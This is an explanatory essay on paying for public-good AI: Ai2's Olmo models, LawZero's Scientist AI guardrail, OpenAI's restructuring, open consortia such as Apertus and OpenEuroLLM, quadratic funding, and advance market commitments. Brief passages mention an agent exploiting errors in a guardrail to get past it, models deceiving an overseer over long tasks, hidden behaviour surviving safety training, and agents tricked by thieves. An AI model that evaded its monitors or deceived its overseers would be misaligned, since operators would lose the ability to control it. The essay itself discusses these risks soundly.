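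Training the larger version, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour, and would just fit within the largest allocation that UKRI offered a single project in 2026. An improved version, Olmo 3.1, scored 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 71% for Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 58% on a set of difficult science questions, against 67% for Qwen. These are good results for a model trained on about a sixth as much text as Qwen, though both models are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

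The final training run is a small part of the cost. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work accounts for 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole effort would have used about $15 million of computing. Companies keep most of their exploratory results private, so each competitor pays to repeat the same failed experiments. Ai2 publishes many of its exploratory results, which may be worth as much to other researchers as its models.

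Ai2's models and datasets have been downloaded more than 50 million times since spring 2024, but download counts are a poor measure of use because one automated script can fetch the same file thousands of times. Studies that needed an open-source model are better evidence, and Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data for paraphrased copies of benchmark questions, and used the checkpoints to show that such copies can make a model's improvement look larger than it is. Another group, including scientists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, studied how models reason about drug names. Ai2 chose these examples, but outside researchers did the studies and could not have done them with a commercial chatbot.

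In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million, and the project runs on Nvidia's chips. The award averages $30 million a year, about a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. The new computers came online in May 2026. By then the project had supported several releases, including Olmo Hybrid, a design that in some cases needs about half as much training data as earlier models.

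### The departures of 2026

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, resigned in March 2026. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, Ai2's chief operating officer and two senior researchers. One of the researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led OLMo and helped lead the NSF project. By August, Farhadi was running Microsoft's Superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Ai2 had paid him about $2.1 million in 2024, so low pay is unlikely to have been his main reason for leaving.

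People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general annual support for Ai2 with funding based on proposals. They expected the new process to favour practical uses of AI over building open-source models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

If the anonymous account is right, the institute is becoming more like an ordinary grantee and risks mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation from its original purpose towards whatever brings in money. A laboratory that has to win support for each project may struggle to keep engineers between projects, and keeping them was the main reason to have a laboratory.

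The releases since March suggest that any drift has been slow. Ai2 published new software for training large models in October and a set of small language models on 30 November. The NSF award also continued under its principal investigator, Noah Smith, which would have been harder if it had belonged to one professor who then left for a company. Practical work can also be a public good. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open-source tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. Governments and farmers may well benefit more from that tool than from another language model. It is less useful to researchers who want to know how language models work, and companies have little reason to give them what Ai2 does.

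### LawZero

LawZero is a newer laboratory with a single research idea. Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving. He expected the money to pay for about 18 months of basic research. LawZero has since received more support, including from the Gates Foundation and the Alignment Project.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. It has no goals, unlike the agents most companies are building. One component proposes theories, and the other answers questions by weighing the predictions of all plausible theories instead of trusting the likeliest one.

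The system could also act as a guardrail for someone else's agent. Suppose an agent proposes to change the settings on a water-treatment plant, and the operator blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. The risk is 0.1% under a theory with a 90% chance of being right, and 20% under a rival theory with a 10% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so the guardrail blocks the change even though the most likely theory implies it is safe.

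Nobody can list and weigh every plausible theory of a water plant, let alone of the world, so LawZero would have to train neural networks to approximate the calculation. An agent trying to get past the guardrail might find the cases where the approximation is wrong. A user could also turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve something and carrying out the answer. The researchers who proposed the system recognise this danger and say that people would need to restrict how others use the system.

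Cost may be the bigger difficulty for a nonprofit. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero planned to start from existing open models, which is a sensible way to test the idea on $30 million. But if the tests succeed, the laboratory would need a near-frontier model, and a government or company as a partner to get one. Its early output was papers and research plans, with no system that outsiders relied on, so donors were still paying for the chance that the idea works.

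### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques, who had helped devise the focused research organization (FRO), started FutureHouse in San Francisco in 2023 with the chemist Andrew White. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was the main donor. FutureHouse gave itself ten years, about twice the usual term of an FRO, to build AI systems that could automate much of scientific research. It also had a biology laboratory, where staff could test what the systems proposed.

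In May 2025 FutureHouse opened a free website with four AI agents. Three searched and summarised scientific papers, including one that specialised in checking whether anyone had already tried an experiment, and the fourth helped to plan chemistry work. The same month FutureHouse described Robin, a system that combined several agents to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Human scientists ran the experiments and found that the drug had the intended effect in cells, though this is far from showing that it helps patients. FutureHouse released Robin's code.

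That November the founders set up a company, Edison Scientific, which took over the website. Edison's main product, Kosmos, can read about 1,500 papers and write tens of thousands of lines of analysis code in one run. Independent scientists who checked a sample of statements in its reports judged 79% of them accurate. A run cost $200 at launch, with some free use for academics. In December 2025 Edison raised $70 million from investors. FutureHouse continued as a nonprofit.

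Running costs help explain the change. If 2,000 laboratories each made one free run a week, and each run used $100 of computing, the bill would be $10.4 million a year. Few donors want to pay that indefinitely, especially when some users are drug companies. Selling the service to those companies and giving academics a discount is a reasonable solution, similar to the vendor's $10,000 price for poor cities in the mediation example.

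The public loses mostly through what the founders do next. Rodriques became Edison's chief executive, and investors who put in $70 million expect the best new methods to go into its products. Anyone can still use and improve Robin's code, but Kosmos was a closed product from the start. Donors who gave to FutureHouse for its ten-year mission got two years of open tools before its most advanced work moved to Edison. They may still feel their money was well spent if Edison survives and keeps its academic discount.

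### How OpenAI changed its structure

The rising cost of research changed OpenAI's whole organisation. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to publish its work and operate "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations.

OpenAI's early funding covered much of what it needed, since it spent about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017. But its researchers were finding that larger models trained on more data kept getting better, and its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars. In 2019 they created a company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested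 $1 billion that year, and in 2023 it agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more.

The nonprofit's board used its control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part of the proposal in May 2025, after objections from former employees and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final reorganisation, in October 2025, removed the caps on investors' returns and made the company a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

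Critics say that OpenAI's restructuring betrayed the purpose for which people had given money and, in some cases, turned down better-paid jobs. The open letter *Not For Private Gain* (2025), signed by former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, opposed the earlier proposal. It argued that the nonprofit's control existed to put the public ahead of investors, and that no sum of money could replace it. The final version met part of this objection, and the attorneys general also required directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. But the boards of the nonprofit and the company had almost the same members, and the events of 2023 suggest that a nonprofit board can't easily overrule a company whose staff and investors oppose it.

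The case for the change is that a pure nonprofit could never have raised the money. If OpenAI had refused investors in 2019, it would probably have become a respected laboratory about the size of Ai2, while Google or somebody else built the leading chatbot. On this view, the founders instead turned donations of about $130 million into one of the largest charitable endowments in history, a stake worth about $130 billion at the reorganisation.

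Whether the foundation gained financially from losing the caps depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, to simplify, that investors and staff had capped claims worth $500 billion and came first in line. If the company eventually paid out $400 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old rules, but would receive $104 billion from its 26% stake under the new ones. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4.5 trillion under the old rules and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. Ignoring its rights to extra shares, it would receive the same amount under both if the total payout were about $676 billion. The new arrangement is therefore safer for the foundation, but it gives up most of the money if AI makes its owners extremely rich, which is the case the caps were meant for.

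The endowment argument also leaves out the public goods that OpenAI itself used to produce, such as its early papers and software. By 2023 it was withholding even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. It released two open-weight models in 2025 but kept its best systems closed. In its tax filing for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" from its mission of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", along with a phrase about financial return. The foundation can now pay other people to produce public goods on a scale that no laboratory could match. But its grants are still tiny compared with its stake in the company, and until it spends much more, the charitable gain will consist mostly of the value of its shares.

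### What does not need a frontier model

Ai2 is large for a nonprofit laboratory, but its whole budget would not pay for one frontier training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4. That figure covers only hardware and energy for the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

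| Spending | Amount | Multiple of Ai2's 2024 expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model | $2.75 million | 0.02 |
| NSF and Nvidia award to Ai2, average year | $30 million | 0.2 |
| MiniMax's research computing, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 1 |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | 3.4 |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | About $5 billion | 34 |
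| Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | 69 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and includes the cost of serving customers. At that rate, Anthropic would spend an amount equal to Ai2's annual budget in about 32 hours. But MiniMax, a Chinese company that releases strong open-weight models, spent about as much on research computing as Ai2 spent on everything, so a well-funded nonprofit might keep up with second-tier companies if it did little else.

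Much public-good work doesn't need a frontier model. Ai2's small Olmicro models, released on 30 November, have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They share one design and one training recipe, so a researcher can see how an ability changes with size, or go back to a checkpoint and try different data. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published the next day, presents an open-source research agent with only 4 billion parameters. Climate models, benchmarks and labelled speech datasets don't require a frontier model either. The builders of a mediation tool can use an open-weight model that someone else paid to train, and spend their money on working with mediators and testing the tool in real disputes.

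A nonprofit can do some safety research without the money to train a frontier model. It can test one for dangerous abilities if it has access, and it can use small models to study the mechanics of learning at low cost. But some behaviour, such as deceiving an overseer over a long task, may appear only in systems far more capable than Olmicro. A nonprofit could look for such behaviour in the strongest open-weight models, but their makers seldom publish the training data, so it might find deception and still be unable to trace where the model learned it.

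## Open-source consortia and publicly funded models

Organisations that cannot each afford to train a model and publish its training data can form a consortium to build one together. Some members lend staff, others supply data or computer time, and some pay fees. The consortium then releases the model to everyone, including organisations that contributed nothing. Consortia have built several language models, along with a close substitute for AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's restricted protein model. The language models are much less capable than the ones Chinese companies give away.

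### Sharing the bill

If some of the hundred cities formed a consortium to build the $2 million mediation tool, the rest could download it for free. Each city would therefore prefer not to join, as long as the others still built it.

A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, partly solves this problem. Each city promises to pay only if enough others do, so no city pays for an unfinished tool. But cities are still tempted to hold back unless the contract requires all of them to sign. If all 100 cities must pay $20,000 each, a city that refuses loses its own $40,000 gain, but it also stops the other 99 from going ahead.

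Consortia mostly survive because members get benefits that outsiders don't. Members help decide which languages or features come first, and their engineers learn how the system works. For a drug company or a supercomputing centre, these benefits can be worth more than the membership fee. This arrangement also means the project will tend to serve its members' needs first.

### Quadratic funding

Another remedy is to reward small contributions with money from a matching pool, which a government or rich donor fills. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed the best-known formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). Under quadratic funding, a project receives

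total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one donor's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. The donors supplied $100 of that and the pool supplies the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the pool adds nothing.

The formula is designed to cancel out free-riding. When 100 people give equal amounts, a small increase in one person's gift raises the project's total by about 100 times as much. Each donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth one cent to that donor. That dollar is then worth a dollar to all 100 donors combined, which meets Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good. The proof assumes that donors know what the project is worth to them and ignore their own share of the taxes that fill the pool.

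Quadratic funding works better for maintaining tools than for building them, because half the money needed to build a tool may buy nothing. To raise $300,000 a year for maintaining the mediation tool, the hundred cities would need to give only $30 each, and the pool would pay the other $297,000. So the method is mainly a way of deciding what to fund, and nearly all the money still has to come from whoever finances the pool.

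Quadratic funding is also easy to cheat. A developer who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts and donates to his own project collects $10,000. Identity checks are a limited deterrent because the hundredth $1 account adds $199 to the total, so a cheat could pay $20 for a convincing false identity and still profit. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, has had to keep filtering out fake accounts.

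Collusion between real donors is harder to stop than the use of fake ones. An employer can ask 100 staff to give $1 each and quietly pay them back. Buterin has suggested reducing the match for pairs of donors who repeatedly support the same projects, but this could also penalize planning departments that all honestly need the same three tools.

### BLOOM

In 2021, the AI company Hugging Face began coordinating BigScience, a research workshop. Its goal was to build a multilingual model that was as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 and that outsiders could study. More than 1,000 researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. France contributed about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. The final training run used 384 GPUs for 117 days, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours.

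BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, as promised. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages, but it was weak for its size. BigScience had trained it on about 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about two per parameter. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, DeepMind researchers reported that around 20 tokens per parameter made better use of the same computing. Seven months after BLOOM came out, Meta released much smaller models that performed better.

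BigScience later produced a version of BLOOM that could follow instructions, but never trained a full successor. The volunteers had other jobs, and the grant of computer time was for one model. Some of them took what they had learned to BigCode, a later consortium that built models for programming. BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest, and any current Chinese open-weight model a tenth of its size would serve a user better.

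### Apertus

Apertus is a language model built by permanent public institutions, the Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, training data and code. EPFL's *Apertus* describes it as "a blueprint for how a trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI model can be developed", and includes a promise of regular updates.

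The Apertus team has so far delivered the updates it promised. In July, CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5, which can understand images and audio and is better at reasoning and using software tools. The team has also released 16 smaller models for cheaper hardware, and plans version 2.0 for 2027.

The partners estimated in their technical report that training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips. That is nearly 9 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $18 million at $2 an hour. The ETH Domain, the federal group of institutions that includes both universities, has also put CHF 20 million into the wider Swiss AI Initiative over four years.

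In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, counts more than 4 million downloads and over 100 derivative models, and says he knows of at least 70 deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, which suits its migration office because it receives confidential papers in many languages. Bajour, a Basel news site, uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

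Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but has not used it for clients. Version 1.5 was better than the first version at following instructions and indicating when it lacked information, but its answers still strayed too often from the sources. One wrong answer arose partly because the search software had retrieved an outdated population figure, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

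Swissinfo also reports that the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a firm that likes Apertus and works with it extensively, said the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Part of the gap exists because the team refuses to train on data it cannot publish or has no right to use. Some users chose Apertus because of this policy. AI Singapore, for example, adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what had gone into the model.

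### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a group of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres. It started in February 2025 and promised a family of open models for 35 languages. heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* gives its budget as €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Over three years, the full budget averages about €620,000 a year for each partner, enough for perhaps half a dozen researchers.

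OpenEuroLLM obtained computing time in addition to its funding, but this took longer. In December 2025, ten months into the project, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) still describes the shortage of computing for the final models as a significant challenge. By then the partners had produced datasets, small test models and software for training across several supercomputers, but no model for general use.

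OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude, in early December 2026. The consortium trained the 9-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per token) and with typical efficiency, this training would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours on the consortium's chips. *Prelude 9B* reports that the model was consistently among the strongest open models tested on multilingual benchmarks, and broadly competitive with similar fully open models in English.

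Prelude is not yet much use to a city. It continues a piece of text but cannot hold a conversation, because the consortium has not trained it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A version that can follow instructions was due within weeks. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the consortium is also still preparing the data from the last training phase, about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, so nobody can yet repeat the whole run. Researchers can already compare checkpoints from before and after that phase.

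About 80% of the training data is English, mathematics and code, which leaves 20% for every other language. Around 40% of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English. A high share of English is reasonable if it makes the model better at reasoning, but it weakens the argument that Europe needs its own models for the sake of its languages.

OpenEuroLLM's next model will have 32 billion parameters, according to its project page. Training it on the same amount of text would take about 4.3 million GPU-hours, which the consortium's grant could cover if experiments and failed runs have not used too much of it. Europe already has a fairly large public model. EuroLLM, a separate EU-funded group, released a 22-billion-parameter model in February 2026, along with a version that follows instructions. *EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos, 2026) reports results competitive with models of comparable size.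 The two groups have worked together on data, but it isn't obvious why the EU needed both.

### OpenFold

OpenFold began because DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code for making predictions but not the code for training it. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere wrote their own training code. Biotechnology and drug companies joined them in a consortium that charges membership fees, and a nonprofit, the Open Molecular Software Foundation, hosts the project.

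AlphaFold 3's licence excludes commercial work, which gave the companies a stronger reason to contribute to OpenFold. The consortium set out to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly (OpenFold3 Team, *OpenFold3-preview*, 2025). In October 2025 it released the preview under a licence that lets anyone use it, including drug companies. In March 2026 it added the training data and the rest of the code so that other laboratories can retrain the model from scratch.

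OpenFold3 comes close to AlphaFold 3 but does not match it. The consortium reports competitive results in most categories and acknowledges that predicting how antibodies bind to their targets needs more work. Tamarind Bio, a consortium member, acknowledges in *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* that the preview trailed AlphaFold 3 on the drug-like molecules least similar to its training data. OpenFold also has open competitors, including Boltz, from MIT researchers, and Protenix, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Biologists now have several good free models, so OpenFold is harder to justify as the only alternative to Google than it was in 2024.

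OpenFold is still the best example here of a consortium that works, partly because its model is cheap to train. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on 256 chips for about 20 days, which would cost about $250,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The members also have private data to combine with the free model. Several large drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, have arranged to train versions of OpenFold3 on their confidential protein structures without sharing those structures with one another. A company that expects to profit from its own version has a reason to help maintain the public one, even if competitors use it too.

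OpenFold has promised long-term maintenance, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025), but has no endowment to pay for it. In the March announcement, the consortium invited new partners to help fund computing, data and software engineers. Nvidia packages OpenFold3 for drug companies to run under Nvidia's own software licence (NVIDIA, 2026). This packaging makes the model easier to use and helps Nvidia sell chips.

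### The gap with Chinese models

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot make the best open-weight models of late 2026. Their large lead is clear even from their older models.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | GPU-hours for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 1.1 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million |
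| Alibaba's Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 33 billion (one of several sizes) | 36 trillion | Not published |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 9 million (estimate) |
| Prelude | December 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | About 1.2 million (estimate) |

Training Apertus took roughly three times as many GPU-hours as training DeepSeek V3 on about the same amount of text, yet Apertus is the weaker model. More public computing alone would not close the gap. DeepSeek V3 uses only a small part of the model for each token, and its engineers had tuned their software closely to their chips. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also don't have to publish their training data, so they can use text that the Swiss team behind Apertus would have to leave out.

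The consortia can fairly reply that they are making a different product, because users can search Apertus's training data for the source of a false claim, which they cannot do with Qwen's. Prelude's architecture comes from Qwen 3, so Alibaba's release has already saved a European public project some work.

### What a free model costs to run

A model's size largely determines who can run it. Prelude would fit on one good desktop graphics card. DeepSeek V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes even in a compact format, which is more than eight standard 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so in practice it needs 16. At $2 an hour each, 16 chips cost $280,000 a year, whether or not they are in use. It would make no sense for a single city to spend that on a tool worth $60,000, but a hundred cities sharing the chips would each pay $2,800 a year.

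In a 2022 study of BLOOM's carbon footprint, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues ran the model on 16 chips for 18 days and handled about 230,000 requests. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to six cents a request. The same chips could have handled more requests for little extra money, which would have lowered the cost of each.

Commercial hosts share chips among thousands of customers and charge by the token. This works well for popular models, but hosts have less reason to keep chips running for a model that few people request. A publicly funded model with a small audience may therefore also need a public host.

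The cost of running a model also depends on the language, because text split into more tokens costs more to process. The OpenEuroLLM consortium built a vocabulary of about 262,000 word pieces for European languages. GeekRadar reports that in the consortium's tests on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, this vocabulary averaged 2.12 tokens a word, against 2.31 for the consortium's smaller one. The difference would save about 8% on processing the same text, though a larger vocabulary also makes the model slightly bigger.

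### The case for public AI

Joshua Tan, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that governments should pay for more than training. They point out that somebody has to run a downloaded model, train it further for particular uses, connect it to other software and keep it up to date. Research funders sometimes pay for the first training run but rarely for inference. One exception is America's National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine the inner workings of large open-weight models without owning the computers needed to run them.

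They also worry that open models are harder to improve using feedback from users. A company such as OpenAI can learn from millions of conversations on its own service. When dozens of hosts serve the same open model, each sees only a fraction of the conversations, and nobody can easily use them all to improve the next version. They propose public funding for running and improving models, access for everyone, and control by institutions that answer to the public. Companies would also have to commit to openness and safety.

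Download counts show that publishing everything about a model is not enough to make it popular. According to Tan and colleagues, in May 2025 users were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters 6 million times a month, and a similar-sized version of Ai2's OLMo 2 only 29,000 times. Apertus took a year to reach 4 million downloads. But these figures do not show that public hosting would help, since Llama was a stronger model and had a famous company behind it.

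The argument is strongest for people who cannot pay. In the mediation example, each of the 30 poor cities was $5,000 short of the cost of running the tool. A government could cover all 30 gaps for $150,000, which is far better value than training another model for those cities.

It is a weaker argument for giving everyone free inference. Suppose a million people each ask a public chatbot ten questions a day, at 1,000 tokens a question and $0.50 per million tokens. That would cost only $1.8 million a year. If each person instead ran one agent a day that used a million tokens, it would cost $180 million. A public service would soon have to ration its use, as the supercomputing programmes do. CSCS has avoided this problem by limiting its new inference service for Apertus to its own users, who are mostly Swiss academics and do not include the town planners.

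Critics also argue that commercial hosting already works. Tan and colleagues answer that hosts can change their terms and model-makers can stop releasing models. The second risk is more serious, because if one host withdraws an openly licensed model, another can offer it the next day, but no host can supply a new version that nobody has trained. Cheaper public inference would also benefit Meta and other companies that build products on open models, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the subsidy would go to them.

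### Adapting an existing model

A government that wants a useful model soon could build on an existing one. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for all 24 official EU languages, trained on text from the EU's institutions. Slator, a news site that covers the translation industry, reports that the department built it on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The release included a version that follows instructions, which Prelude lacked when it came out five months later.

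Adapting an existing model is also much cheaper than training one from scratch. Ai2's $2.75 million training run for its larger Olmo 3 model covered roughly 6 trillion tokens. Training an existing model of the same size on another 100 billion tokens of, say, Dutch court records and council minutes would cost about a sixtieth as much, or $46,000. Adapting a strong Chinese model saves even more, because a public body probably could not reproduce the original at any price it would be willing to pay.

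Governments still have good reasons to train some models. Chinese models tend to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, and further training may not remove this behaviour completely. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model could survive standard safety training. A government that has only a model's weights cannot check the original training data for anything that might cause such behaviour. It also depends on companies that may stop giving their models away.

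These reasons justify having a few fully open models and a team that knows how to train them, but not a separate model for every country. Ai2 already publishes the complete record of Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter model, so the next public project has to offer something Olmo lacks. Apertus does this with its range of languages and its care over copyright. OpenEuroLLM may do so if its larger model is good and it finishes publishing the data. Neither would be the obvious base for a mediation tool, because its users care more about the quality of the conversation than the origin of the training text. A city building such a tool would do better to adapt the strongest model whose licence and behaviour it can accept, and test it thoroughly.

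### Current AI

Current AI, the largest dedicated fund for public alternatives, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest AI* (2025) describes a $400 million investment from the French government and other funders, including Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation. The fund planned to widen access to datasets and pay for open-source tools and infrastructure.

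Most of Current AI's money was still unspent well over a year after its launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that by July 2026 the organisation had "just started spending" and commitments had passed $400 million, including €100 million from France. That total had barely grown since the launch and was about 16% of the $2.5 billion Current AI hopes to raise over five years.

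Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, stresses that its backers are funders, not investors, so nobody expects a financial return. Current AI can therefore pay for the dull work that consortia struggle to fund, such as maintenance and inference. Its $400 million would pay for about nine consortia with OpenEuroLLM's budget, or keep 100 sixteen-chip servers running for 14 years.

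## Advance market commitments

Under an advance market commitment (AMC), a funder makes a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist. The funder pays only if somebody builds the product, it meets a stated specification and buyers want it, whereas consortia, laboratories and grantees usually get their money before anyone knows whether the result will be good. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 as a way to get vaccines for the diseases of poor countries. Donors first tried one on a vaccine against pneumonia, and a group of companies now uses a looser version to buy carbon removal. In December 2026 Britain awarded the first contracts under an AMC for AI chips.

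### The hold-up problem

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to build a tool that audits AI agents, for example by checking whether a thief could trick an agent that handles a company's payments. Each audit would cost $1,000 to run and be worth $15,000 to the buyer and the other people the agent might harm. Before the tool exists, a government that wants audits might be willing to promise $11,000 for each one. Once the tool exists, the same government has a reason to offer only $3,000, because the developer has already spent the $20 million and $3,000 still more than covers the cost of running an audit. A developer who expects the lower offer won't build the tool, since it might not recover the $20 million.

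Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is worst when one buyer dominates. In *Accelerating Innovation for Climate and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), the transcript of an event at the think tank CGD, Kremer gives the example of a better way of teaching young children to read. It could be enormously valuable, but the government, as the main customer, could push the price down or get the method elsewhere. Well-meaning buyers can cause the problem too, as when an aid agency insists on cheap vaccines so that it can reach more children this year.

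*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models the argument formally. A firm first pays for research and factories, then bargains with a donor over price and quantity. The earlier spending has no effect on the bargain because that money is gone whether or not they agree. The firm keeps only part of the gain from each sale, so it builds too little capacity or never develops the product.

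### The parts of a commitment

An AMC fixes the reward before the firm spends anything. The auditing tool would need a contract with roughly these terms.

| Part | Purpose | Auditing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | States what the product must do | Finds 80% of the flaws planted in a set of test agents, with few false alarms |
| Judge | Decides whether the product qualifies | A testing laboratory with no stake in the developer |
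| Subsidy per unit | Rewards the developer for each sale | $8,000 an audit |
| Buyer's payment | Tests whether anyone wants the product | $3,000 an audit |
| Cap | Limits the funder's bill | 5,000 audits, or $40 million |
| Later price ceiling | Keeps the product affordable after the subsidy ends | About $1,000 an audit, the cost of running it |
| Binding contract | Stops the funder from backing out | Money in escrow, and a right to sue |

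The contract has to fix the buyer's payment as well as the subsidy. Otherwise, a buyer who knows that the developer gets an $8,000 subsidy for each sale could demand the audit for free. The payment also protects the funder from subsidizing a product that meets the specification but is useless, because the funder pays only if someone buys it. Kremer and his co-authors call the payment a "kill switch" for this reason.

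The escrow account matters just as much, because in the model a donor who can spend the fund on something else gives the firm no more reason to invest than a donor who promised nothing.

### What the auditing tool would cost

The developer thinks the tool has a 40% chance of working and would sell 5,000 audits if it did. At $3,000 an audit, the developer would earn a margin of $2,000 on each, or $10 million in all. With a 40% chance of success, the expected margin is $4 million. Development costs $20 million, so no firm builds the tool. Society loses as a result, because each audit is worth $14,000 more than it costs to run, and the expected benefit of $28 million (40% of 5,000 × $14,000) exceeds the development cost.

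A subsidy of $8,000 an audit closes the gap:

0.4 × 5,000 × ($2,000 + $8,000) = $20 million

The fund must hold $40 million in case the tool works. The fund has a 60% chance of paying nothing, so its expected payment is $16 million.

A $16 million grant would also let the developer break even, so the AMC is no cheaper on average. But under an AMC, the developer loses money on a bad idea instead of the funder. A grantmaker might give $16 million to a persuasive team whose real chance of success is 10%. If that team knew its chances, it would ignore the AMC, because it would be spending $20 million for an expected return of $5 million.

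Making developers carry the risk raises the subsidy needed, because they want a return on money they tie up for years. If the developer spends the $20 million now, earns everything three years later and needs a 15% annual return, the subsidy has to rise to about $13,200 an audit. The fund then holds $66 million, with an expected payout of $26 million. For a government that borrows at 4%, that payout is worth about $23 million today, while a grant that achieved the same result would cost about $17 million.

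Attracting a second developer is also expensive. Suppose each has an independent 40% chance of succeeding, and they split the market if both do. Ignoring the three-year wait, the subsidy must be $10,500 an audit for both to enter, but the chance of getting at least one working tool rises from 40% to 64%.

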